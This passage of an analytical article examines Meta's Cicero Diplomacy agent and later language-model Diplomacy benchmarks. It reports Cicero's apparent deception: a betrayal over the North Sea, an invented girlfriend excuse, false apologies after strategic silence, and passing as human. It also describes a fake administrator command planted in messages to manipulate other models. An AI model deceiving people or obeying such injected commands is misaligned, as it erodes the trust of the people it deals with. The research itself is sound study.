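During the negotiations, Cicero gained about one matching support every two games and three decisive ones every eight games. It still coordinated less well than the people it beat, which suggests that its advantage came from something other than coordination.

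These figures may understate what talk did for Cicero. Its orders at the start of a turn could already reflect conversations from earlier turns. The figures also don't count truces that prevent fighting along a border, though such a truce may free several units to fight elsewhere.

### Silence in simulated games

In games between programs, two versions of Cicero were tested without sending messages. One read the messages it received, while the other's planning ignored them. Each version played 280 games against six copies of another program, and the standard errors are between 1 and 2 points.

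| Version of Cicero | Score against six programs that imitated people | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and writes | 32.0% | 14.3% (an even share) |
| Reads only | 13.7% | Not tested |
| Neither | 10.8% | 10.5% |

Cicero lost 18 points against the imitators when it could not write. It lost another 3 when it could not read either, a difference small enough to be chance. But the imitators grew friendlier with every extra message, and Bakhtin and colleagues warn that such opponents may be unreliable for judging dialogue. Reading may also be worth little to a player that never writes, since others have less reason to tell it anything.

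The games against copies of Cicero are better evidence, because extra messages hardly swayed those copies. Against them, the version that neither read nor wrote messages scored about a quarter less than an even share. The researchers did not test reading and writing separately against these opponents, so the loss could come from either.

### More victories, less cooperation

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure Cicero's communication separately from its tactics. They organized 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. People filled 69 of the 168 places and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Negotiations lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league, and games usually ended after fourteen movement turns.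 Players knew from the start that they would face a program.

To detect persuasion, the researchers had to know what players had planned before they talked. They used the following steps:

1. People entered their planned orders before each negotiation began. For Cicero, the researchers recorded the intents behind its messages.
2. A program translated each message into abstract meaning representation, the formal notation described earlier, and extracted the moves that the message proposed or promised.
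3. The researchers compared these moves with the orders the players had planned and with those they finally gave.

Suppose England suggests that Germany move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden. If *m* is the suggested move, *I* is the set of orders Germany planned before the negotiation and *F* is the set it finally gave, the attempt counts as successful persuasion when

*m* ∈ *F* and *m* ∉ *I*.

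England has therefore persuaded Germany if Germany planned to send its fleet to the North Sea but sends it to Sweden instead. To measure deception, the researchers counted broken commitments, in which a player promises a move but leaves it out of their final orders. For example, Germany breaks a commitment if it agrees to go to Sweden but attacks Norway. As in Peskov's games, people also marked which messages they sent were lies and which ones they received seemed to be lies.

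The program's translations scored 22.8 out of 100 for agreement with human annotators before training on Diplomacy messages, and 66.6 after training and other improvements. In a check of about 4,800 messages, the test for persuasion had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. The test for broken commitments had a similar recall, 0.71, but a precision of only 0.51. In one case, Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if it lost Serbia, and the program translated this as a promise to move to Serbia. Neither test could handle a general promise of alliance.

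### Victories and persuasion

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. But they held 59 per cent of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Each copy won about 20 per cent of the time, and each person at most 6 per cent. This is a large advantage, and some of the people were top players.

Cicero averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers. The gap was widest for Austria, at 7.9 centres to 1.0, and very small for Italy, at 4.1 to 3.9. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people do relatively well with powers such as Italy, which have to coordinate armies and fleets carefully. But the samples are small, and people played England only five times.

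Both people and Cicero tried to persuade someone in about 8 per cent of their messages, but people succeeded more often.

| Who tried to persuade whom | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A person, another person | 21.1% |
| Cicero, a person | 10.9% |
| A person, Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero, another copy of Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero partly made up for this by writing more. Each copy of Cicero sent people about 70 messages per game, while each person sent other people about 33. At the rates above, each changed about 0.6 human orders per game. But a copy had about three people to write to and a person had about two, so Cicero changed fewer orders per recipient.

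People were also more suspicious of Cicero than of each other. They believed 14.4 per cent of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people, although Cicero broke its commitments slightly less often than they did. They marked 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2 per cent of those to people. Some of Cicero's failures to persuade may therefore have come from players' distrust of a machine, which would have mattered much less in the league.

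That explanation depends on how well players could recognize Cicero. Their guesses had an average F1 score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 at the end of the game, and Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people who know such programs exist can identify Cicero reliably. But if the score measures only the detection of Cicero, someone who called every opponent a machine would have scored about 0.8, because about two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero. The rise during the game does suggest that people learned something from playing, though only 29 per cent agreed in the survey afterwards that they could identify all the programs.

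### Do tactics explain the wins?

Wongkamjan and colleagues argue that Cicero wins through tactics, because it beats people while persuading them less often than they persuade each other. They also ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent ordinary messages in 60 games, only messages about game actions in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the remaining 60.

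The kind of message made little difference. Copies of Cicero that discussed only game actions did best, but they finished with an average of 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* repeats the argument that Cicero succeeded mainly through strategy, and suggests that special training in communication may matter less than people had thought. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Cicero did not beat people by being more persuasive than they were, but does not show how Cicero would have done if it could not talk.

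The test for persuasion measures how Cicero's messages affected other players, but not what Cicero learned from theirs. For example, if England truthfully says it will leave the Channel, Cicero can use its own fleet elsewhere and gain from the conversation without persuading anyone.

The games between copies of Cicero do not settle whether talking helps it win. The confidence interval allows for a gain of nearly a fifth over the 4.9 centres with which an average player finishes. The copies also share a planning method and a value function, so they can predict one another more easily than they can predict people, and their messages reveal less.

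A comparison with random messages also does not show how much silence hurts a player, because even an irrelevant message shows that the sender is willing to talk. People who get no answer may look for another ally and then attack the player who did not reply. The simulated games provide indirect evidence for this. In them, a program that imitated human moves but sent no messages scored only 1.1 per cent against six imitators that did write. But the human games these programs learned from cannot show whether silence causes hostility, because people may stop writing once they have decided to attack.

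Cicero did this too. Zijlstra recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that it often stopped writing to a player whom its next move would hurt. The next turn, it would apologize for not seeing the player's message in time. He says the excuse worked surprisingly well, and the player often kept cooperating, as long as Cicero did not repeat it to the same player. If his memory is accurate, Cicero's messages sometimes preserved an alliance that its tactics had endangered. The persuasion test would miss this benefit whenever the player had not yet planned to retaliate.

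### Cicero as an adviser

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) offered Cicero's suggestions to 41 players over twelve games. Some of the players had never played Diplomacy before. On each turn, the system randomly assigned each player to receive suggested messages, suggested moves, both or neither. The researchers estimated how each kind of advice affected the number of centres a player gained.

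Players did best with both kinds of advice, slightly better than average with advice on moves alone, and worse with advice on messages alone. This fits the view that Cicero's tactics were more useful than its messages, but it also suggests that the messages may help when they accompany recommended moves.

The evidence is weak because players seldom used the messages as written. Beginners accepted 6.3 per cent of them and experienced players 3.4 per cent, although many of the other messages they sent were close to the suggestions. Beginners accepted 32.6 per cent of the suggested moves. Players said the messages were useful for quick exchanges but often did not suit their alliances or more complicated plans. Changing the advice every turn also makes it hard to detect the value of a relationship that takes several turns to build.

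In one case, Cicero's suggested messages missed a chance to get help from a third power. Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, Cicero suggested evasive replies. Italy's player ignored them and asked Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, to support the Italian army there. Turkey agreed, and Italy held Warsaw.

Copies of Cicero also played in these games and won eight of the twelve. If the 41 people each played once, Cicero held about half of the places and would have won about six games had it played only as well as they did. Gu and colleagues did not vary what these copies could read or write.

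### The missing experiment

A direct test would place one copy of Cicero in each game with six people who did not know which player it was. Every copy would use the same planning module, and the organizers would choose at random how each one could communicate.

| Version | Does its planning use messages? | What does it send? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Its usual messages |
| Small talk | Yes | Friendly messages with no proposals or information |
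| Silent reader | Yes | Nothing |
| Writer only | No | Its usual messages |
| No-press | No | Nothing |

Comparing the small-talk version with the silent reader would show how much staying silent hurts the agent's results. Comparing the full version with the small-talk version would show how much the content of its messages adds, and comparing the full version with the writer would show the value of using other people's messages in planning. The writer's dialogue model would still need to read the conversation, or people would stop cooperating because its replies made no sense.

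Nobody appears to have run this experiment with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games in which Cicero could communicate little more than its intended moves. These games would show whether its ordinary conversation matters, but Cicero would still make proposals rather than play in silence. The two 2025 papers on Wongkamjan's publications page, one on Cicero as an adviser and one on using its value function to detect lies, do not include the planned games.

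The main obstacle is the number of games needed. If scores vary as much as Diplodocus's did, each version would need about 125 games for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 points, and about 500 for a difference of 5. Five versions would need at least 625 games, but Cicero's league had only 40 games in eight weeks.

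## Was Cicero honest?

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest. Peter Park, a researcher at MIT who studied its games, told Courthouse News that it was "a master of deception". The disagreement depends partly on what counts as dishonesty. Suppose Austria hopes that Italy's army in Tyrolia will support its move into Bohemia. Italy could mislead Austria in four ways:

- Lying: Italy promises support while planning to attack Vienna.
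- Changing plans: Italy promises support and means it, but later decides to attack Vienna.
- Withholding: Italy plans to attack Vienna and does not mention it. It may stay silent, or write only about Turkey.
- Making a mistake: Italy promises support from an army that cannot reach Bohemia, because it has misread the map.

A change of plan can become withholding if the player doesn't disclose it. Italy was honest when it made the promise, but after it decides to attack, it misleads Austria for as long as it lets Austria rely on that promise.

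### What did Meta claim?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had used the planning module to make Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", although dishonesty is common in Diplomacy. The sentence gives no figure for how often Cicero was dishonest. On Reddit, MetaAI_Official wrote more specifically that Cicero did not intentionally lie, but that it might change its plans and not do what it had discussed.

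The researchers had a practical reason to base messages on Cicero's real plan, because an ally can support a move only if it knows what the move is.

Andrew Goff, the former world champion who worked on Cicero, gave a second reason in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. He said Cicero did better when it did not lie, even if it told players it was attacking them. A player who has heard the truth about an attack is more likely to believe a later promise of peace. Goff compared this to how the best human players learn that lying is a poor strategy.

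But Cicero did not work this out itself. The researchers built honesty into the system because its planning module could not estimate how a lie would affect trust on later turns. Removing the intents and filters did not lower Cicero's score in simulated games, so those games did not confirm Goff's view either. The opponents in those games were programs, however, and people may react more strongly to being lied to.

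### What did the design allow?

The dialogue model based each message on the orders Cicero planned at that moment, but its messages sometimes contradicted those orders. In the researchers' test, the filter meant to catch these contradictions let through roughly 760 messages, including 7 that contradicted the orders. At that rate, Cicero would have sent about one such message per game. The estimate is rough because the test messages came from an early version of the program.

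Cicero's intents covered orders only up to the next turn on which units move, so if it promised an alliance for the whole game, it had no plan to keep or break that promise. Intents also did not cover its explanations for past moves or its reports of what other players had said.

Cicero could change its plans very easily. It recalculated them whenever it sent or received a message, and a promise added little to the value of the promised orders. Suppose Cicero has promised to support England, and the imitation model gives a 95 per cent chance that a person would keep this promise and 5 per cent that they would attack instead. With λ at 0.003, keeping the promise earns a bonus of

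0.003 × log(0.95/0.05) = 0.009,

or 0.9 percentage points of the final score. Cicero would attack if that were worth any more than this. Its next message to England would reflect the new plan, but no rule required it to send one before the orders were due.

Cicero's design also let it withhold information. Its messages did not have to mention every planned order, and the value filter could discard a draft that warned a player of an attack by Cicero.

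### The North Sea

Park told Courthouse News that Meta's sentence about honesty struck him as "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". He and his colleagues searched the game transcripts that Meta had released and published their findings in May 2024 in the *Patterns* paper *AI deception*. The LessWrong essay *we need to talk about cicero* discusses their main example.

Cicero played France, and people played England and Germany. Cicero first arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England there if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought it had French support.

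Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before it made the promise to England. That order rules out a single change of plan after the promise, but it doesn't rule out two changes, in which Cicero dropped the betrayal before making the promise and returned to it afterward.

| What Cicero wrote | Its plan if the promise was a lie | Its plan if it changed its mind twice |
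|---|---|---|
| Asks Germany which of them should enter the North Sea | Help Germany | Help Germany |
| Promises to defend England there | Help Germany | Defend England |
| Tells Germany to attack | Help Germany | Help Germany |

Changing plans twice in one negotiation would be odd for a person but not for Cicero. It considered a partly random sample of orders each time it planned, so it could switch back and forth between two plans of nearly equal value. The dialogue model may also have contradicted its intent without the filter catching it. Or Cicero may have had no plan that matched the promise, because the promise applied only if someone invaded and an intent could not contain a condition.

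The last message to Germany is easier to judge. By then, Cicero planned to help Germany, and it cited England's mistaken belief to encourage Germany instead of correcting England. Even if the earlier promise was not a lie, Cicero was at least withholding information from England.

A record of the intent behind the promise would show which explanation is right. If the intent had France defending England, the promise was sincere and Cicero later changed its plan. If the intent had France helping Germany, the promise was false when Cicero made it, and the rejected drafts would help explain why. If the value filter removed drafts that might alert England and kept the promise, Cicero selected a false statement for its strategic benefit, which is as close as it could come to a premeditated lie. If every draft promised to defend England, the dialogue model probably failed to follow its intent.

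Researchers could also run Cicero again from the same position and conversation, since Meta AI released the code and offered access to the model on request. Many runs would show how often Cicero plans to defend England, but not what it planned in the original game.

The LessWrong essay accepts that Cicero could have changed its plan between every pair of messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. It argues that an intention must be reasonably stable to count as one, and that observers should judge Cicero by whether its words and actions together misled and harmed another player. In the essay's example of an honest change of mind, someone agrees to share a flat, is then offered a dream job in another town, and tells the prospective flatmate right away. Cicero did not promptly tell England about any change of plan.

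This is a good reason not to call Cicero's conduct honest, but the cause still matters because each cause would need a different remedy. If the dialogue model's messages contradicted its intents, the researchers would need a better model or filter. If Cicero dropped sincere promises too easily, they could give promises more weight in planning or require Cicero to announce when its plans changed.

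The essay also infers from Cicero's success that it must have used close to the ideal amount of deception. That does not follow, since Cicero's tactics may account for most of its wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that in later games against people, Cicero broke its commitments slightly less often than the human players did. Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Park, saying in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

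Meta did not contest the findings about deception when the news agency AFP asked about them. It replied that Cicero was "purely a research project", that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research in its products (AFP in Taipei Times, 2024). The reply addresses the danger of using Cicero elsewhere, but not whether Cicero was "largely honest".

### An invented girlfriend

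In another of Park's examples, Cicero went offline briefly during a game and later gave an excuse about a girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest it may have increased the other player's trust by making Cicero seem like a person with a girlfriend.

The excuse was false, but it was probably a mistake. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the dialogue model tended to invent details about a personal life, because people often mention theirs during games. The researchers' list of blocked words and phrases did not catch this excuse.

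The intent contained only orders, so it could not have prevented the excuse, and a record of it would reveal little about the excuse. The drafts and their scores would be more useful, since they could show whether the value filter had ranked this excuse above a more truthful answer. Whatever its origin, the excuse supported the opponent's false belief that Cicero was a person.

### Silence and excuses

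Cicero could also mislead players without stating a false plan, by not writing to those it was about to hurt. Markus Zijlstra recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that it also sometimes stopped writing when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested one that was worse for Cicero. By his account, the dialogue model drafted honest messages about Cicero's plan, and the filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt Cicero's position.

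If the value filter worked as Bakhtin and colleagues describe, it removed at most three of the eight drafts, so it cannot have caused this silence by itself. The other filters may have rejected the rest, or the scheduling model may have predicted that a person would stay silent.

Goff remembers Cicero's behaviour a little differently. He told Vice that it did not volunteer information without a reason but would usually answer a specific question honestly. Both accounts could be right if the exceptions were mostly cases in which an honest answer would have hurt Cicero's position. Neither Goff nor Zijlstra gives figures.

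Zijlstra's strategic reason for avoiding lies is that each one reduces other players' trust. Suppose a lie would gain Austria 2 points of the final score this turn, but the loss of trust would reduce its score by half a point on every later turn. The lie would be worthwhile only if fewer than four turns remained. Silence does less damage because it has innocent explanations, such as missing a message during a five-minute negotiation with six other players.

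Cicero's later apologies, in which it said it had not seen a message in time, depended on this ambiguity. But Cicero updated its plans whenever a message arrived, so unless the message came at the very end of the negotiation, the excuse was false, and a person who wrote it would be lying.

*AI Finds A Way* presents this as something Cicero learned to exploit, and Park similarly told Courthouse News that AI systems generally deceive because deception turns out to be the best way to do well at the training task. That explanation fits Cicero's messages poorly, because the researchers trained the dialogue model to imitate people, not to win, and the self-play that trained the planning module contained no messages. Zijlstra himself suggests that Cicero apologized because people in the training games often did so after a silence. The value filter could have favoured an apology that made the recipient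 seem more cooperative, but it considered only the current turn and could not plan a silence on one turn and an excuse on the next.

### Should the players have known?

The researchers also did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing against a program. WebDiplomacy told its users only that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game allowed them to play against programs.

Bakhtin and colleagues defend their decision not to tell players about Cicero in their supplement. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected that disclosure would make the comparison with people unfair. Players might have tried to find the program, as some had in the team's no-press games, and then treated it better or worse than a person. After the league, the researchers told all the participants about Cicero, asked for consent before publishing their conversations,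 and gave them ways to contact the team.

Later evidence from USC Viterbi supports the concern about fairness, reporting that people lied more to Cicero once they had recognized it as an AI. But the researchers could have told players that one of their opponents was a program without saying which one, as in the Diplodocus tournament. Cicero's opponents could then have decided whether to take part, although some would probably have spent the game looking for the program, and they might have suspected human players too.

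Park and colleagues call for "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to disclose when people are dealing with an AI. Their proposal concerns AI systems in general, not the league. Bakhtin and colleagues mention mandatory disclosure as a safeguard against manipulation by similar technology, but only for commercial and political uses.

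## Can general-purpose language models play the full game?

Cicero divided planning and talking among several specialized parts. In 2023, researchers began giving the whole job to a single general-purpose language model, which reads the board and the conversations as text, writes the messages, and then writes the orders.

Using one general-purpose model to plan and write messages avoids some of the hardest work in building Cicero, since nobody has to label millions of messages with intents. But the model needs a board description it can interpret, a way to retain agreements between turns, and enough command of the notation to write legal orders. General-purpose models can do all this well enough to finish games. Their strength is harder to judge because most published results compare them only with one another.

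### Early attempts

Mukobi and colleagues tested language models on *Welfare Diplomacy*, a variant in which a power earns a welfare point each year for every supply centre that is not supporting a unit. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no outright winner, and each player's result is its total welfare points.

Suppose France and Germany have five centres each. Neither earns anything if each keeps five units, but both earn three points a year if they agree to keep two units each. Both can therefore gain without taking anything from a third power, which is impossible when the players divide a fixed score. But if Germany disarms and France does not, France can invade.

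*Welfare Diplomacy* tested several models, including GPT-4, on a variant of Diplomacy, giving them instructions but no training in it. It found that the best models achieved high total welfare but could be exploited by other players. A model that readily disarms will do well among similar models but badly if one of the others attacks.

Guan and colleagues introduced Richelieu in 2024. *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes it as an attempt to improve a language model's play through self-play, in which the program learns from its own past games.

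### How the harness works

Alexander Duffy, Samuel Paech and five colleagues built the harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* for models with no special training in the game. An existing game engine tracks the board and resolves the orders.

For each unit, the harness's description of the board gives the neighbouring provinces, the nearest units of other powers, the nearest supply centres to capture and the shortest route to each, worked out separately for armies and fleets. In one example, the entry for Russia's fleet in Sevastopol lists a possible move to Armenia and names the Turkish units in Ankara and Smyrna that could support that move, so a model playing Russia has the information to request Turkey's support.

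A model has a harder time seeing which other powers it could help, because the list of possible orders includes support for a power's own units but not for other powers' units. If a model playing Turkey promised to help Russia into Armenia, it would have to work out the right order itself.

The descriptions may also contain mistakes. An example for an Italian army in Venice lists Tyrolia as an unowned supply centre, although Tyrolia is not a supply centre. In an earlier version of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the same example gives the army's route to Vienna as Tyrolia and then Bohemia, although Tyrolia borders Vienna. These errors may be in the illustration and not in the software. A model that relied on such descriptions would misjudge what Italy could capture and how soon it could attack Vienna.

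Each turn has four steps:

1. Each model receives the position, the recent orders and their results, its current goals, and entries from a private diary that it has kept during the game.
2. The models negotiate, for three rounds in the main benchmark. In each round they all write at the same time, to any players they choose or to everyone.
3. Each model writes a private summary of what it has agreed, what it intends to order and whether it will keep its agreements. It also updates its goals and labels every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally.
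4. Each model reasons about its moves in writing and then gives an order for every unit.

If a model takes longer than 30 seconds or gives an unusable answer, the harness tries again. If that also fails, the unit holds or the model sends no message.

The instructions for the summary include a warning that the model will not see the full negotiation again when it chooses its orders. A promise missing from the summary may therefore have no effect on the model's moves, even if it was made in good faith.

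### Illegal orders and idle units

In the benchmark, the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders. If errors were independent, a player with ten units would get all ten orders right on 54 per cent of turns at the lower rate and 22 per cent at the higher. Most models made more errors as they gained units, but the number hardly grew for OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro.

Errors especially harm allies, because an attack by one power with the support of another needs two legal orders. At an error rate of 14 per cent, at least one would fail about a quarter of the time, even if both players were honest. A player who didn't receive promised support couldn't tell whether the partner had made an error or broken the promise.

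The models were also too passive. Many of the smaller ones ordered their units to hold more than half of the time. The researchers suggest that the models' training data included too little about Diplomacy strategy, and they tried to correct the problem with three increasingly forceful sets of instructions. The first told models to support their own attacks first and their allies' moves second. The second described nearly every hold as a wasted turn, and the third warned models that they would never win by holding.

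| Instructions | Share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% |
| First revision | 45.8% |
| Second revision | 40.8% |
| Third revision | 24.1% |

Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, won three of ten games as France with the original instructions and nine of ten with the third revision. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, so the same model can look weak or strong depending on what its instructions emphasize.

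Some smaller changes also reduced errors. A short list of possible moves helped, although it only repeated information the model already had. Leaving out the record of earlier orders, which models tended to copy, also helped. Twelve worked examples of support orders made ordinary moves succeed more often but had little effect on the support orders themselves.

Another way to improve a model is to train it on the game. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes training Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, by rewarding it for good results. The model calls software tools to check the position, list its legal orders or send a message, rather than working from one long description of the board.

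### Scores against weak opponents

In June 2025, before the paper appeared, the online publication Every presented public games among 18 models as an alternative to fixed tests that the best models had begun to ace. Diplomacy results vary widely from game to game, so the paper's benchmark used a more controlled setting. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, with the original, simpler instructions. Games ended no later than the in-game year 1925.

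A model's score for a game was

*Y*ₐₗᵢᵥₑ + *C* + *W* × (*Y*ₘₐₓ − *Y*wᵢₙ).

*Y*ₐₗᵢᵥₑ is the year the model was eliminated, or the last possible year if it survived. *C* is its final number of supply centres. *W* is 1 if it won and 0 otherwise, so the last term rewards an early win. The published scores make sense if years are counted from 1900. A model eliminated in 1910 would score 10, one that survived with 16 centres would score 25 + 16 = 41, and one that won with 18 centres in 1915 would score 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

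The table compares these scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The ± figures appear to be 95 per cent margins of error.

| Model | Chatbot Arena rating | Diplomacy score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1451 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1420 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1409 | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 1396 | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1330 | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
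| Llama 3.3 70B | 1316 | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1397 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 1345 | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1319 | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1329 | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 1349 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1340 | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The benchmark separates strong models from weak ones but cannot rank the top six, whose scores are within about three points of one another. A model that survived every game would need only four or five centres to match the lowest score, and France starts with three.

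Duffy's team concludes that larger and more capable models play better. Scores have a correlation of 0.65 with Chatbot Arena ratings, which accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation in scores. One clear exception is Llama 3.3 70B, which has the lowest Arena rating of the twelve models but finished sixth, ahead of the much larger Qwen3-235B.

This benchmark's scores do not show how much negotiation contributed, because a model could do well simply by attacking six weak and passive opponents. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* notes that many studies of language models focus on how games end and leave the negotiations relatively unexplored.

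### With and without messages

The relationship labels suggested that talk helped o3 stay on good terms with other powers even when it had many units. Powers usually rated a player less favourably as it gained units, and they were much less friendly to Kimi-K2, although its score was almost as high as o3's.

The researchers repeated the benchmark for both models without messages to test whether good relations had lowered o3's score by making it less likely to take territory from its allies. In these games o3 led by 3.1 points (*p* = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points in the games with messages (*p* = 0.79).

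The result fits their explanation, but the evidence is weak. Judging from the *p*-values, the standard errors of the two gaps are about 1.3 and 2.4 points, which gives the 2.45-point change between them a standard error of about 2.7. Chance could easily account for a change of that size. All seven players also behaved differently in the silent games, and Kimi-K2 may simply have been hurt more than o3 by being unable to threaten or bargain.

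### Replaying a single turn

A full game can require hundreds of messages, and many factors besides the one a researcher wants to test affect its result. Duffy's team therefore developed Critical State Analysis, which replays one important turn between 30 and 120 times under different conditions. It uses about one eightieth as much text as playing the same number of games to 1930, and 120 replays of a turn cost less than $10.

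The researchers used this method to study persuasion in a position set in spring 1920, in which Turkey had four supply centres and every other power considered it an enemy. Three models took turns playing Turkey, and Mistral-Small played all the other powers. The researchers instructed the model playing Turkey to improve its relationships using one of six approaches: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake command.

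For the fake command, Turkey's messages included a line written to look like an order from an administrator. It told the recipient to obey Turkey and begin its reply with "Yes, my liege". The researchers did not tell Mistral-Small how to treat such a line.

Each persuader tried each method 20 times. An attempt succeeded if the other power changed its label for Turkey from "enemy" to anything better.

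- Fake commands succeeded 31 per cent of the time. They worked about as often as the best of the other methods but moved the labels more than twice as far.
- Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Lies and apologies both did markedly better than reason, empathy or fairness, which had little effect.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive. GPT-4.1 mini could hardly change any labels without the fake command.

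The fake command exploits a weakness of language models that human players do not share, so its success is weak evidence of skill at diplomacy. The other results depend on one small model's responses, and another model might respond more to reason and less to apologies.

A change of label is also a much weaker result than a change of orders, which Wongkamjan and colleagues required in their test of persuasion. If Russia relabels Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" but still attacks it, Turkey has gained nothing. Comparing Russia's orders after each kind of message could have tested whether the messages changed its moves as well.

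### What changed since Cicero?

A model in the harness can reason in writing about the other players' possible moves, but unlike Cicero, it has no separate search to check whether an attractive deal would be disastrous.

In one game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. In the autumn of 1903, Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Turkey agreed, although it could have defended itself. On the next turn, Russia took Constantinople and moved to capture Ankara, and by the autumn of 1905 it had eliminated Turkey. Cicero had faced a similar request when England asked it to pull its armies back from Kiel and Holland, and its planning led it to refuse.

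Cicero also wrote its messages to fit a plan, whereas a model in the harness negotiates first and then records its intent. Such a record would have been useful in the dispute over Cicero's promise to defend England in the North Sea. But a model's intent may change between sending a message and writing the record, so researchers cannot tell from the record whether a promise was sincere when the model made it.

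General-purpose models have a large advantage over Cicero in the range of things they can say. Playing France, Kimi-K2 told Italy to withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, it offered to move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany and to discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps, and it threatened war if Italy refused. Cicero's intents could not have expressed this ultimatum. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, did everything France asked, but France still invaded in the spring of 1908.

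A single general-purpose model can also connect what different players write, because it has access to all its messages at once, whereas Cicero kept its conversations separate when it predicted orders. For example, the model can take a French warning about Germany into account when it writes to Germany. It may not weigh the warning sensibly, though, because it has no equivalent of the calculation Cicero used to allow for deals it could not see.

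### Rankings and leagues in 2026

CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists results for 15 models on an evaluation of that name. Gemini 3 Pro is first with 60 per cent, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 57. AFM-4.5B, a small model, is last with 31. CodeSOTA does not explain what the percentages measure. They average 49.5, which would fit a measure based on pairwise comparisons, where the average model comes out ahead half the time. They cannot be ordinary win rates in games among seven equally strong players.

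Five of the models also appear in the 2025 benchmark.

| Model | Score as France in the 2025 benchmark | Diplomacy Arena |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | 58% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 57% |
| o4-mini | 39.1 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 | 38% |

The five models are in the same order in both rankings, except that Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash swap places. This makes it more likely that both rankings reflect real differences in playing strength, even though the first benchmark alone could not separate these models. But every model on CodeSOTA's list dates from 2025, so the list is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

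Other competitions compare instructions instead of models. Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* argued in August 2025 that anyone could greatly improve a model's play by coaching it. Good Start Labs' *AI Research Through Gaming* invites people to write prompts and strategies, enter them in tournaments, and watch the models play.

Softmax's *Cogplomacy* is a continuous league of this kind that had reached round 475 by October 2026. Every entrant's program runs on Anthropic's Claude, and the entrant supplies only the prompt. Before each set of moves, all seven players write at the same time. Each can send one public message and up to six private letters, and then all must give their orders.

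With only one exchange of letters per turn, players can't answer a proposal before moving. If England proposes a joint attack on Denmark while France proposes one on Holland, neither can accept the other's plan in time. They would have to choose the target a turn ahead or agree in advance whose proposal to follow.

Players can attach formal pledges to their letters, such as promises to keep the peace, give support, or stay out of a certain province. The pledges are not binding, but the software checks them against the orders and marks any breach on the map as a stab. A program can therefore verify part of an agreement, as it could with DeepMind's contracts, while the rest stays in ordinary language. Players know one another only by country name, so they cannot carry a grudge or a friendship into the next game.

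In October, the seven entrants' ratings ranged from 850 to 1158. They all used Claude, so the differences must come from their prompts or from chance. Such a league can show which instructions work best for one model, but its ratings don't measure how Claude compares with Gemini or GPT.

More recently, Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had AI models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower. A few players know they are on the evil team and try to mislead the rest, who do not know whom to trust. Patel saw models carry out elaborate secret schemes together and others reason their way to exposing them, though he also found limits in their long-term strategy. This suggests that recent models are good at coordinating in private and detecting deception. But Blood on the Clocktower assigns players to teams, while Diplomacy players have to find allies and decide when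 to leave them.

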